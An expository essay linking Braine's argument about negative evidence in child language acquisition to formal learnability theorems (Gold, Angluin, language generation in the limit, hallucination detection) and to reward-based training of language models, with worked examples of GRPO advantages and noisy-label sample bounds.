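# Does learning from feedback require correct-answer signals? Braine's argument, reward models and preference training

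## Braine's argument and the kinds of feedback a learner can get

In learning from feedback, a person, an animal or a machine produces an output, gets a reaction to it, and changes its later outputs as a result. The output may be a child's sentence, a student's answer or a computer program's solution to an equation. A reaction that depends on whether the output is right, such as a teacher's red mark or the result of running code against a test, is a *correctness signal*. Many reactions are not correctness signals, such as a parent's laugh, a customer's five-star rating or a nod from a listener who hasn't followed. Whether learners can do without correctness signals is an old question in the study of how children acquire their first language. It is also a current question in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models by trial and error on rewards that are often noisy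 or indirect, and sometimes unrelated to whether the answer was right.

A correctness signal might be necessary for learning something, only helpful, or sufficient, so that a learner who has it needs little else. People easily confuse these claims. The psychologist Martin Braine gave the classic statement of the claim that it is necessary, and concluded from it that children must learn grammar differently from how most of his colleagues thought.

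### The argument of 1971

In the 1960s, much research on child language took its framework from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *What Became of LAD?* (Levelt, 1975) traces the rise and decline of that framework. Chomsky proposed a Language Acquisition Device, or LAD, which takes in utterances and produces a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates every sentence of the language and no other string of words. Infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of utterances, so the device has to favour some over others. Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller expected little from clever induction and relied mostly on inborn knowledge of what a human language can look like, which leaves the child a narrow range of candidate grammars to check against what it hears.

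Braine's objection was to the checking. His chapter "On two types of models of the internalization of grammars" appeared in 1971 in *The Ontogenesis of Grammar*, a volume edited by the psychologist Dan Slobin. Its argument runs like this:

1. A learner who tests hypotheses about grammar must be able to find out which hypotheses fail.
2. Children get little information that a sentence is ungrammatical.
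3. They ignore much of what they do get.
4. Children learn the grammar of their language anyway.
5. So children do not learn grammar by testing hypotheses.

In *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, a review of the debate that followed, Watkins (1987) says Braine may have been the first to raise the difficulty. The first premise is a point of logic, while the second and third are factual claims that Braine based on what he and a few others had seen. According to Levelt, they observed that adults speak to children in highly grammatical sentences, seldom correct syntax, and hardly ever present a faulty sentence labelled as faulty. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, accepted both factual premises, citing Braine and a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon of how parents react to children's errors.

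The best-known evidence comes from Braine's attempts, over some weeks, to correct his young daughter, who used "other one" where English has "other". When she asked for "other one spoon", he told her that she meant "the other spoon". She agreed, and asked for "other one spoon" again. He had her say "other", then "spoon", then the two together. She did, and then asked whether she could now have the other one spoon. The story became popular in classrooms. Estigarribia (2013), in *Fun things kids say / "Attention grabbers"*, recommends it to teachers alongside a similar one from the psychologist David McNeill, in which a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother supplies "Nobody likes me". MacWhinney (2004) reproduces that exchange in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*. After eight rounds, the mother told the child to listen carefully, and the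 child brightened and said "Nobody don't likes me."

These stories are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, describe Braine's and McNeill's reports as a scattering of anecdotes, and two children resisting two corrections cannot establish how children in general respond to correction. McNeill's child also did not entirely ignore the mother. The child's final version has an *-s* on "like" that the earlier ones lacked, so the child picked up something from the correction but applied it to the wrong part of the sentence.

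### Why correct sentences never expose a rule that is too broad

The first premise is true only in a narrower form. A learner can discover many mistakes from *positive evidence* alone, meaning examples of what is correct, such as the grammatical sentences a child hears. *Negative evidence*, information that something is incorrect, matters for one kind of mistake in particular.

Pinker's later textbook chapter, *Language Acquisition*, treats a language as a set of strings and describes four ways a learner's guess can differ from the target language. The guess may have nothing in common with the target, as with a child who says "we goed" and "we breaked it" and never a well-formed sentence. It may partly overlap with the target. It may be too small, so that everything the child says is English but the child cannot produce "we broke it". In these three cases, the child will eventually hear a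 sentence that its grammar cannot produce, which reveals the error. Finally, the guess may contain the whole target and more, as with a child who says both "we broke it" and "we breaked it". Adult sentences cannot reveal this error, because the child's grammar already allows all of them.

A toy language, adapted from an example of MacWhinney's, makes this easy to check. Let the letters stand for words, and suppose that the language has exactly three sentences: AC, ABD and ACD. A learner who has heard all of them settles on these rules, where brackets mark a part that may be left out:

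- S → AP (BP)
- AP → A (C)
- BP → (B) D

A sentence S therefore begins with A or AC, and then either stops or continues with D or BD. That makes six strings: A, AC, AD, ABD, ACD and ACBD. Only AC, ABD and ACD are correct. However long the learner listens, it may hear only these three, all of which its rules predict. A learner whose rules allowed only AC and ABD would discover its mistake on first hearing ACD. But hearing correct sentences can't show a learner that its rules are too broad, so somebody would have to say that ACBD is wrong. The mathematician E. Mark Gold had turned this observation into a general theorem in 1967, four years before Braine's chapter.

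A learner can get negative information without an informant by noticing which strings never occur. Suppose the learner expects its six strings to occur equally often. The chance that ACBD would be missing from twenty sentences is (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6 per cent, and the chance that all three faulty strings would be missing is (1/2)²⁰, or roughly one in a million. A learner who keeps count would soon suspect that the missing strings are faulty. This is *indirect negative evidence*, and Ramscar and colleagues (2013) argue that children use it. They compare it to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story whose failure to bark reveals the culprit.

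However, this inference depends on the learner's expectations about frequency, and many grammatical sentences are rare. MacWhinney searched about three million utterances in CHILDES, a database of transcribed talk with children, and found the sequence "may have been" five times. A child who never heard it and took its absence as proof of error would wrongly reject "It may have been raining." So a weaker version of the first premise still holds. A learner who guesses too broadly and can't draw reliable conclusions from absence needs somebody or something to mark the errors.

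Even with this reduced premise, Braine's conclusion follows only if children who test hypotheses guess too broadly, which they may never do. The linguist C. L. Baker proposed in 1979 that inborn constraints keep children from adopting any rule that positive evidence could not later correct. As Watkins explains, this proposal rests on a distinction between benign and embarrassing errors. "Goed" is benign because children keep hearing "went" in its place. "John donated the museum a painting" is embarrassing because children who hear both "John gave a dish to Sam" and "John gave Sam a dish" could extend the pattern to "donate", and there is no single irregular form they would hear instead of the faulty sentence. Baker's theory implies that children should not make embarrassing errors, but they do. The psychologist Melissa Bowerman recorded her own children saying "I said her no", "Don't say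 me that" and "Choose me the ones that I can have", the last of these past the age of five.

### Braine's alternative

Braine proposed what he pointedly called a discovery procedure in place of hypothesis testing. Levelt recounts that linguists had used the term for a mechanical method that derives a grammar from a body of utterances, and that in 1957 Chomsky had dismissed the project of formalising such methods as unreasonable.

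In Braine's version, the learner scans each incoming sentence for pattern properties, such as which kind of word comes first or which words go together, and registers them in a temporary memory. A property that recurs before its trace has faded moves to a more lasting store, and after enough recurrences it becomes a permanent part of the learner's grammar. Properties that do not recur are forgotten. The learner never makes a guess and waits to be told whether it is right, so learning can continue without that feedback.

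The design's second advantage is that it tolerates errors in the input. The strict hypothesis tester that Pinker describes goes through the possible grammars in order and rejects any that conflicts with a sentence in the sample. If an adult makes a single slip of the tongue and the learner takes it for a real sentence, the learner will reject the correct grammar. Under Braine's scheme, the slip leaves a trace that fades, because people rarely make the same slip twice in the same way. Children also hear few such errors. By one estimate that Pinker's chapter reports, 99.93 per cent of the speech they hear during the language-learning years is grammatically well formed.

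The scheme deals less well with patterns that are too general. Recurrence explains why a learner picks up patterns and not accidents, but overly general patterns also recur. Every "gave Sam a dish" and "told me a story" strengthens the pattern of verb, person, thing, and nothing in the process as described weakens its extension to "donate". Levelt makes the related point that Braine aimed his observations about missing correction at the nativist version of the LAD, but they count just as much against a version that relies on powerful general induction. To avoid overgeneralizing, a discovery procedure has to store its patterns narrowly, with particular words attached, or let a specific pattern override a general one. Braine's later work leaned towards narrow patterns. In a study of toddlers' first word combinations, he described formulas of limited scope, each built round one word or phrase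 with a slot to fill, such as "all gone" followed by the name of whatever has gone.

Braine's alternative therefore removes the need for a correctness signal in acquiring patterns, but leaves open how learners stop applying patterns too broadly. His critics and successors have mostly argued about this second problem.

### What feedback can convey

Part of that argument depends on the meaning of "feedback", a word that covers reactions carrying very different amounts of information. The table sorts these reactions by the most a learner could learn from them.

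| What comes back | What it conveys | To a child | To a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | An output that is correct | A parent rewords the child's sentence in correct form (a *recast*) | A worked solution to imitate |
| A right/wrong mark | Whether this output is correct | "No, we don't say that" | A program checks the final number |
| A score | How good this output is on some scale | A teacher's grade for a story | The share of software tests that a piece of code passes |
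| A comparison | Which of two outputs is better | "I liked it better the first way" | A rater picks one of two replies |
| A proxy | Something that tends to accompany correctness | The listener understands and fetches the spoon | A user clicks the thumbs-up |
| Nothing about correctness | Nothing that bears on whether the output is right | A smile that comes whatever the child says | A reward assigned by coin toss |

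The rows are not quite on one scale, because "proxy" describes where the information comes from, and a proxy can be a mark, a score or a comparison. A *preference comparison*, the judgement that one response is better than another, can be accurate even when both responses are wrong. A signal can also be reliable about the wrong thing. Levelt notes that mothers often correct their children's factual errors but not their syntax. A child who says "Her curl my hair" while the mother is doing so may well hear "yes", which is a correctness signal for the facts but not for the grammar.

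Even the top row gives the learner less information than it seems to, because the learner gets the right answer without being told that its own answer was wrong. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a child who says "He turned the light on" and a parent who replies "Yes, he turned on the light." Both sentences are grammatical, so a child who treated every rewording as a correction would give up a correct construction, but a child who treated none of them as corrections would miss the cases where the parent has repaired an error.

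Feedback on an output also doesn't identify the fault in the hypothesis that produced it. A learner of the toy language who says "ABD" and hears "right" learns nothing about what is wrong with its rules, because the correct rules also produce ABD. If it says "ACBD" and hears "wrong", it knows that its grammar is wrong somewhere, but not which rule to change. It might forbid B after C, which rules out ACBD but still allows the incorrect sentences A and AD. Or it might abandon the rules and memorise the three sentences it has heard, which happens to be right here but would be hopeless for English. Similarly, a child who says "Nobody don't likes me" has repaired the wrong rule. Morgan and colleagues argue that recasts in real conversation have the same limitation, because they do not show the child how to modify its grammar and the child must work that out by induction.

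Language models have this problem too. A model can make two errors that cancel out and still reach the right number, and a grader that checks only the number will mark the whole solution correct.

### How trial-and-error training uses a reward

A language model in training is a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Trial-and-error training, which engineers call reinforcement learning, shifts those probabilities according to a *reward*, a number given to each response. One widely used recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

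1. Sample several responses to the same prompt from the model.
2. Give each response *i* a reward, *r*ᵢ.
3. Compute each response's *advantage*: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that responses with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In its simplest form, the adjustment moves the model's parameters θ in the direction of the sum of *A*ᵢ ∇θ log πθ(*y*ᵢ | *x*) over the group, where πθ(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability the model gives to response *y*ᵢ on prompt *x*. Practical versions also limit how much a single update can change the model.

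In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks each response right or wrong. The reward can also come from a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how a person would judge a response. Developers usually train reward models on preference comparisons and use them where no program can check the answer.

Suppose the model is prompted to calculate 17 × 24, and its four sampled answers are 408, 398, 418 and 400. Only the first is correct, so a sound verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes 408 more likely and the other answers less likely.

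If the verifier mistakenly accepts 398 as well, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update now pushes the wrong answer up as hard as the right one, and pushes the right one up less than before. If all four rewards are equal, because the answers were all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no push.

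Because step 3 subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, only an answer's score relative to the others in its group affects its advantage. If a lenient grader gives four wrong answers partial credit of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.087, and the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as in the first example. The least bad of four wrong answers is therefore reinforced as strongly as a right answer among three wrong ones. The update treats even a true right/wrong mark as a comparison among the answers the model happened to produce.

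Every part of the response also gets the same advantage. If the model wrote twenty lines of working before "408", the update makes all twenty more likely, including any that were mistaken or irrelevant. Training can separate the useful lines from the rest only over many prompts, because useful lines appear more often in responses that score well.

Unlike the learner in Braine's first premise, which keeps a hypothesis until something refutes it, a policy assigns probability to many possible responses and shifts probability among them. Later marks can therefore undo the damage from a mistaken one, provided that enough of them are right. But the update can strengthen only responses the model has sampled, so if 408 is never among them, even an accurate verifier cannot reward it.

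## What theorems say about learning from correct examples alone

Gold's 1967 theorem extends the problem of over-broad rules from one toy language to every possible learner. It is the strongest mathematical support for the claim that learners need negative evidence, but it rests on assumptions about what the learner must achieve and how the examples arrive. Later theorems changed those assumptions one at a time and found that learners still needed negative evidence in some cases but not in others.

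### Identification in the limit

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner knows in advance a class of languages that includes the target language. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, describe his two ways of supplying examples. A *text* is an endless sequence of strings from the target, in any order and with repeats allowed, that includes every string in the target. An *informant* is an endless sequence of all possible strings, each labeled as inside or outside the target.

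After each example the learner guesses a language. It *identifies the target in the limit* if, after finitely many examples, it settles on a correct guess and never changes it again. The learner can't tell when this has happened, because it can't rule out that a later example will force a change. A class of languages is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever the order of the examples. The definition has to cover a whole class because identifying one language is trivial for a learner that always guesses that language.

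Numbers can stand in for strings. Take the class that holds {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, one set {1, ..., n} for every n, together with the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards. Suppose that some learner could identify every one of these sets from a text. An opponent who knows how the learner works could then choose the examples like this:

1. Show the number 1 over and over. This is a text for {1}, so the learner must at some point guess {1}.
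2. When it does, show 2 over and over. Some 1s followed by endless 2s are a text for {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}.
3. When it does, move on to 3, and carry on in the same way for ever.

Every whole number eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for the set of all whole numbers. But the learner guesses a finite set infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer. Therefore no such learner exists. The proof holds however clever the learner is and however fast it computes. A learner that guesses "all whole numbers" early avoids this problem but fails on the finite sets, because no member of {1, ..., 7} contradicts its guess.

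The same class is easy to learn with an informant. The learner guesses "all whole numbers" until it meets an example labelled "not in the set". If that example is 8, this one label shows that the guess was too broad and that the target is one of the seven sets from {1} to {1, ..., 7}. From then on, the learner guesses the set that runs from 1 to the largest member it has seen. That guess becomes correct when the target's largest member appears, and it stays correct. If the target is the set of all whole numbers, no example is ever labelled "not in the set", and the first guess stays correct.

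Gold's general results, as Pinker describes them, are similar. With an informant, a learner can identify any language in a huge class, the primitive recursive languages, by strict hypothesis testing. From a text, no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as the precise form of an argument for innate knowledge. They reasoned that if children get no negative evidence, something else must keep them away from guesses that only negative evidence could correct. Since that something seemed specific to language and unlearned, they concluded that it must be inborn. The theorem supports only the first step, that something must restrict the child's guesses, because it shows that a child can't be equally ready for every language in a very broad class. A class that can't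 be learned from correct examples alone may still contain smaller classes that can. If the set of all whole numbers is removed from the example above, a learner can identify every remaining set by guessing that it contains every number up to the largest one seen. The theorem doesn't show what narrows the child's range of guesses or whether the restriction is specific to language.

### Angluin's tell-tale sets

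In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages a learner can identify from correct examples. Her condition applies to countable classes, whose languages can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern version that sets aside whether a computer program could do the learning. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no other language in the class both contains T and lies inside L. A countable class is identifiable from text if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale.

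Tell-tales are enough because they let the learner guess safely. If the learner has seen all of T and every example so far fits L, it can guess L without risk of a permanent error. If L is wrong, the target can't be a smaller language inside L, because the target contains T and the definition rules such a language out. The target must therefore include some string that L lacks, and that string will eventually appear among the examples and show that L is wrong. So the learner guesses the first language on the list that fits the sample and whose tell-tale it has already seen.

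In the number example, {n} is a tell-tale for {1, ..., n}, since none of the smaller sets contains n. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of numbers has a largest member m, and the smaller set {1, ..., m} also contains that collection.

A broad hypothesis prevents learning from correct examples only when no finite set of those examples rules out every narrower hypothesis in the class. For example, a learner can identify any set in the class made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, even though the multiples of 1 are all the whole numbers and contain every other set. The set {i} is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any set in the class that contains i also contains all of i's multiples. The learner can succeed by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.

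### When absence counts as evidence

Gold's opponent may choose the worst possible examples in the worst possible order. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, object that this amounts to a parent who would deliberately mislead a child through an unlimited series of wrong hypotheses. If the examples are instead drawn at random from the target, a learner can treat missing strings as evidence, as in the toy language, where their absence soon became suspicious. The learner can calculate the strength of this evidence with Bayes' rule.

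Suppose that a learner is considering a narrow hypothesis, {1, ..., 10}, and a broad one, {1, ..., 20}, and begins with only 10 per cent confidence in the narrow one. It assumes that each example is an independent draw and that all members of the target are equally likely. Any particular number up to 10 then has a probability of 1/10 if the narrow hypothesis is true and 1/20 if the broad one is, so each such draw doubles the odds in favour of the narrow hypothesis. After k draws, none of them above 10,

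odds (narrow : broad) = (0.1 / 0.9) × 2ᵏ.

Five draws bring the odds in favour of the narrow hypothesis to about 3.6 to 1, a confidence of 78 per cent. Ten draws bring them to about 114 to 1, or 99 per cent, so the learner has come to reject 14 without anyone labelling it as wrong. A single 14 at any point would eliminate the narrow hypothesis.

The broad hypothesis ends up less probable because it spreads its probability over numbers that never appear. A preference for simple hypotheses would not have this effect. Pinker describes a procedure, due to the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, that searches for the simplest grammar that fits the sample. If the target grammar is complicated, the procedure never finds it, because a grammar that allows every string of words is simple and no sentence contradicts it. In 1969 James Horning avoided this problem by attaching probabilities to the rules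 of a grammar, so that the calculation penalizes a grammar that allows too much. He proved that a learner of this kind converges on a correct grammar.

Yang and Piantadosi built a working learner on the same principle. It sees only correct strings, and its hypotheses are small computer programs that generate strings, with a prior that favours short programs. They tested it on 56 artificial languages. It learned simple repetition, as well as languages in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's, or by equally long runs of b's and c's. It learned one language, modelled on Chinese number words, only approximately. The result shows that the Bayesian approach works in practice on small problems, though the set-up was favourable because the examples were random draws from the target language.

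Doubling the odds is justified only under that assumption. If a teacher picks only small numbers whatever the target is, every example is equally likely under both hypotheses, and a learner who knows this stays at 10 per cent. A learner who doesn't know it and keeps doubling the odds will become almost certain of the narrow hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

The learner also needs to know how often each string should occur. Suppose the broad set includes the numbers from 11 to 20, but together they make up only 1 per cent of draws from it, with the rest spread evenly over 1 to 10. Each draw from 1 to 10 then favours the narrow hypothesis by a factor of 0.1 / 0.099, or about 1.01. Ten such draws raise the learner's confidence in the narrow hypothesis from 10 to 11 per cent, and it needs about 690 to reach the confidence that ten gave before. A learner that doesn't know how rare the larger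 numbers might be can't choose a sample size at which their absence becomes convincing.

A related idea from Feldman needs no probabilities. If the learner knows a time by which every sentence up to a certain length will have appeared, then any string of that length or shorter that hasn't appeared by then is ungrammatical. This gives the learner as much information as labelled errors would. Pinker doubts that children could use it, since the speech they hear never stops including short sentences.

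### Producing new sentences without identifying the language

Another way around Gold's theorem is to require less of the learner. Pinker reports a 1974 result by Wharton that a learner can find, from correct sentences alone, an arbitrarily close approximation to any primitive recursive language, though it may never find the language itself. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), the learner only has to respond to each example with a string from the target language that it has not yet seen, rather than name the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is correct. As in Gold's model, nobody tells it whether its outputs are right.

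They proved that one method achieves this for every countable collection of infinite languages. The languages must be infinite because a finite one would eventually run out of new strings.

Some collections make the task easy. Suppose the target is an unknown arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, which may continue upwards from a starting point or extend forever in both directions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that no learner can identify these progressions from examples. But a learner that has seen 5 and 11 can safely produce 17, 23 and 29, because the step size must divide 6. The learner doesn't need to know whether 8 belongs to the target, or whether the progression continues below 5.

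In harder collections the examples may not guarantee any new string at all, and the learner has to take risks that pay off in the end. Let the collection be L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. After t examples, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method is as follows:

1. Take the first t languages on the list and discard any that lacks one of the examples.
2. Among the remaining languages, pick out each one that lies inside every remaining language before it on the list. They call such a language *critical*.
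3. Take the last critical language and produce its first string that is not among the examples.

Suppose L₁ is the set of all whole numbers, L₂ the even numbers and L₃ the multiples of 4, and the target is L₂. After the examples 4, 8 and 12, all three languages are consistent with the examples and critical. The learner chooses L₃ and produces 16, which is correct even though L₃ is the wrong language. If the next example is 6, L₃ is no longer consistent, so the learner chooses L₂ and produces 2. A learner that always chose the first consistent language would have stayed with L₁ forever and could have kept producing odd numbers.

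The general proof has two steps. First, the target becomes critical after finitely many examples and remains so. Only finitely many languages come before it on the list, and any that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some string that will eventually appear as an example and rule it out. Second, by the definition of critical, any critical language further down the list is contained in the target. So once the learner's search extends as far as the target, the last critical language is either the target or a part of it, and all of its strings are correct, even though the learner never finds out which language is the target.

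This theorem is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a learner needs a correctness signal to produce correct output. But it does not solve Braine's puzzle, because the method achieves correctness by narrowing what the learner produces. As examples accumulate, the learner's output may cover less and less of the target language. A child who learned this way would speak grammatical English but use fewer and fewer constructions.

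Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better method could avoid this retreat. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that it usually can't. They point out that a model that produced only the sentence "I am a language model" would never produce anything false, so they also require breadth, meaning that the strings the learner can produce must grow to cover all the unseen strings of the target. For most collections, and for a large family of generators that includes models that predict one word at a time, they proved that no learner can achieve both breadth and correctness from correct examples alone. This holds even when the examples are drawn at random, provided that the learner isn't given the distribution. If the learner also receives wrong examples labelled as wrong, it can achieve both for every countable collection.

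### Recognising errors

Judging another's output is harder than producing correct output. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must decide whether a language model ever produces false statements, called hallucinations. K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector sees an endless sequence of true statements and can check whether any given statement is in G. It succeeds if, from some point on, it correctly judges whether all of G lies inside K.

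They prove that a detector can do this for a countable collection if and only if a learner could identify the collection from correct examples. The "if" direction is simple, because a detector that can identify K can compare more and more of the model's possible outputs with its current guess at K and report any that fall outside it.

The other direction uses a detector to build a learner. The learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's output. The examples eliminate candidates that lack part of the target, and the detector eliminates those that contain anything outside it. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the target.

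The number sets show why detection fails without identification. Suppose the model can produce every whole number, and the truth is either all whole numbers or some set {1, ..., n}. The opponent from Gold's theorem shows 1 until the detector reports errors, as it must if the truth is {1}, then shows 2 until it reports errors again, and so on. The truth is then the set of all whole numbers, so the model never errs, yet the detector keeps raising false alarms forever. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the multiples of each whole number, but this is a poor example because the greatest common divisor identifies the true set, so by their own theorem a detector exists.

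Adding examples labelled as false removes the difficulty for every countable collection. The detector checks whether the model can produce each statement labelled false. If the model makes errors, one of them will eventually appear with its label and the detector will report it; otherwise, the detector reports nothing.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert labels are necessary for detecting hallucinations, and that their theorems help explain the success of training on human feedback. The second conclusion goes further than the proof, because their detector eventually receives a correct label for every possible statement, whereas human raters label a tiny fraction of statements, make mistakes, and often say only which of two answers they prefer. The paper lists noisy labels and other kinds of feedback as open problems.

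### Questions, false examples and certainty

An informant labels strings in an order the learner doesn't control. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, introduced a model in which the learner chooses a string at each step and asks whether it is in the target. This question, called a *membership query*, always gets a truthful answer.

The number of queries matters. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a fixed finite number of queries adds nothing to what a learner can generate, because the learner can guess the answers instead. Whenever it would have asked about a string, it assumes the answer is "no", unless the string has already appeared among the examples. If the string appears later, the learner corrects the answer and reruns its reasoning from that point. Because the number of queries is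 limited, it makes only finitely many corrections, and after the last one all its assumed answers are true.

With unlimited queries, a learner can generate from some collections that it otherwise couldn't. These collections are all uncountable, meaning too large to fit into any numbered list, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method already handles the countable ones. Unlimited queries help far more with identification. Bai and colleagues show that they allow a learner to identify the target in any countable collection.

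A single labelled error made the number sets identifiable, but a fixed number of queries would not. A learner with ten questions might ask about ten large numbers and hear "yes" each time, which would rule out only some of the smaller sets and leave the rest of the original class. The label "8 is not in the set" was decisive because 8 happened to be outside the set, and a learner cannot know in advance which question will get that answer.

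False examples harm generation less than they harm a strict hypothesis tester. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a learner can still generate from every countable collection when an opponent adds any finite number of false strings to the examples. If the opponent keeps adding false strings forever, the guarantee for all countable collections holds only when their share of the examples shrinks to zero. But Bai and colleagues constructed an uncountable collection from which a learner can generate given perfect examples, but not if the opponent adds one false string or omits one true one.

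None of this lets the learner know that it has succeeded. Mansouri and colleagues studied *certifiable* generation, in which the learner must at some point declare, correctly, that everything it will produce from then on is valid. A learner can do this for a given class of languages exactly when each language in the class contains some finite set of examples such that all the languages in the class containing those examples have infinitely many strings in common. The arithmetic progressions meet this condition, because all progressions that contain the same two different numbers also have infinitely many others in common.

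For many classes of targets, a learner that sees only correct examples can't certify that its outputs are correct. Suppose the target is all the whole numbers except one. The learner can succeed by producing any new number apart from the smallest it hasn't seen. Once every number below the missing one has appeared, the smallest unseen number is the missing one, and all the learner's outputs are correct from then on. But the learner can't tell when this has happened, because any number it hasn't seen might be the missing one. If it can ask questions, it can find the missing number by asking whether 1, 2, 3 and so on are in the target until the answer is "no".

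If the class also includes the full set of whole numbers, and that set is the target, every answer is "yes", and no number of yeses rules out a gap further on. By Mansouri and colleagues' criterion, even unlimited truthful answers can't give certainty here, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees that a learner can generate correctly without any answers. Correct examples therefore make it much easier to produce reliable output than to justify confidence in it.

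### From the theorems to real training

A language model has a fixed number of parameters, each stored to limited precision, so it can only be in one of finitely many states. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that by Angluin's condition every finite collection of languages is identifiable from correct examples. For each narrower language in the collection, a language's tell-tale needs only one string that the narrower language lacks. Read literally, Gold's impossibility result therefore does not apply to any actual model, but there is still no guarantee about how long learning takes.

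Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner that has seen a million even-length strings still can't be sure that the next will be even, so no sample size guarantees that it will identify the right language. Generation is easier, because for any finite collection of languages there is a number of distinct examples after which a learner can always produce valid new strings. That number can be very large, however. Mansouri and colleagues describe pairs of languages that machines with a number of states proportional to n can recognise, but for which 2 to the power n² examples may not be enough. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰.

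Gold's learner would also need an impractical amount of computing time. It goes through grammars one by one, and Pinker calculates that for the simplest kind of grammar, with seven words and seven internal states, it would have to test more than 10¹⁰⁰ candidates before moving on to anything more complex. Gold also proved that no general method is faster than this one on every language. A theorem about what happens in the limit can thus guarantee success that would take too long to reach in practice, and it can also rule out perfect learning where imperfect learning would be enough.

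These delays arise in the worst case, and real data are seldom that bad. Mansouri and colleagues show that one well-chosen example is enough to certify an infinite supply of valid strings for the same pairs of languages that may need more than 10³⁰ badly chosen examples. Developers train language models on text that falls between these extremes, chosen neither by an opponent trying to mislead the model nor by a teacher. This text is also not a clean random sample of true or grammatical statements, which the Bayesian calculation requires.

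The theorems also assume an exact boundary between right and wrong. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some real statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate, and they suggest that a negative result in their simplified setting is a strong sign that real detection is even harder. That inference is sound for some of their simplifications, such as giving the detector unlimited computing power and error-free examples, which no real detector has. But their standard of success is also much stricter than any engineers use. A model counts as hallucinating if it can make one false statement among infinitely many, and the detector must eventually be right about every possible model. Their theorem does not rule out a detector that catches 95 per cent of a chatbot's false statements, which would be valuable.

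The model with membership queries is the closest of these to trial-and-error training with a verifier. In Bai and colleagues' method for unlimited queries, the learner produces a string and asks whether it belongs to the target language, much as a language model submits an answer for marking. The learner works through groups of candidate languages in order and permanently abandons the current group when the answer is "no". This is safe only because the answers are always true, since one false "no" could make the learner discard the group that contains the target. A language model's policy can recover from a false mark because training only shifts its probabilities.

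## What theory says about learning from noisy or wrong rewards

Test suites, answer keys and human raters all make mistakes, so a learner that drops a hypothesis at the first contradiction would rarely succeed in practice. A learner that weighs many pieces of feedback against each other can tolerate many random errors, but even a few errors that follow a pattern can make it fail.

### Random errors in labels

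*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) asks how many examples a learner needs when some of the labels are wrong. In its illustration, a new customs official is learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, colleagues search every traveller thoroughly and tell the official which ones were smuggling. The official has to choose one of N candidate rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule must misjudge no more than a share ε of travellers.

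If every label is correct, the official can choose any rule that fits all the travellers so far. A single overlooked suitcase can ruin this method, because the true rule then no longer fits. Angluin and Laird's learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose each label has the same independent chance η of being wrong. The true rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, so its disagreement rate is η. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers has a disagreement rate of

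d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If η is below one half, every rule with an error above ε disagrees with the labels more often than the true rule does, by more than ε(1 − 2η). The learner needs enough examples to detect a difference of that size, and halving the difference quadruples the number. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the resulting bound on the number of examples, m, as

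m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²),

where η_b is an upper limit on η that is itself below one half.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, and the official must judge 80 per cent of travellers correctly (ε = 0.2) with 98 per cent confidence (δ = 0.02). If none of the labels are wrong, the bound is 576 travellers. It rises to about 1,600 if 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, 14,400 if 40 per cent are, and 1.4 million if 49 per cent are. At 50 per cent the labels contain no information, so no number of them is enough.

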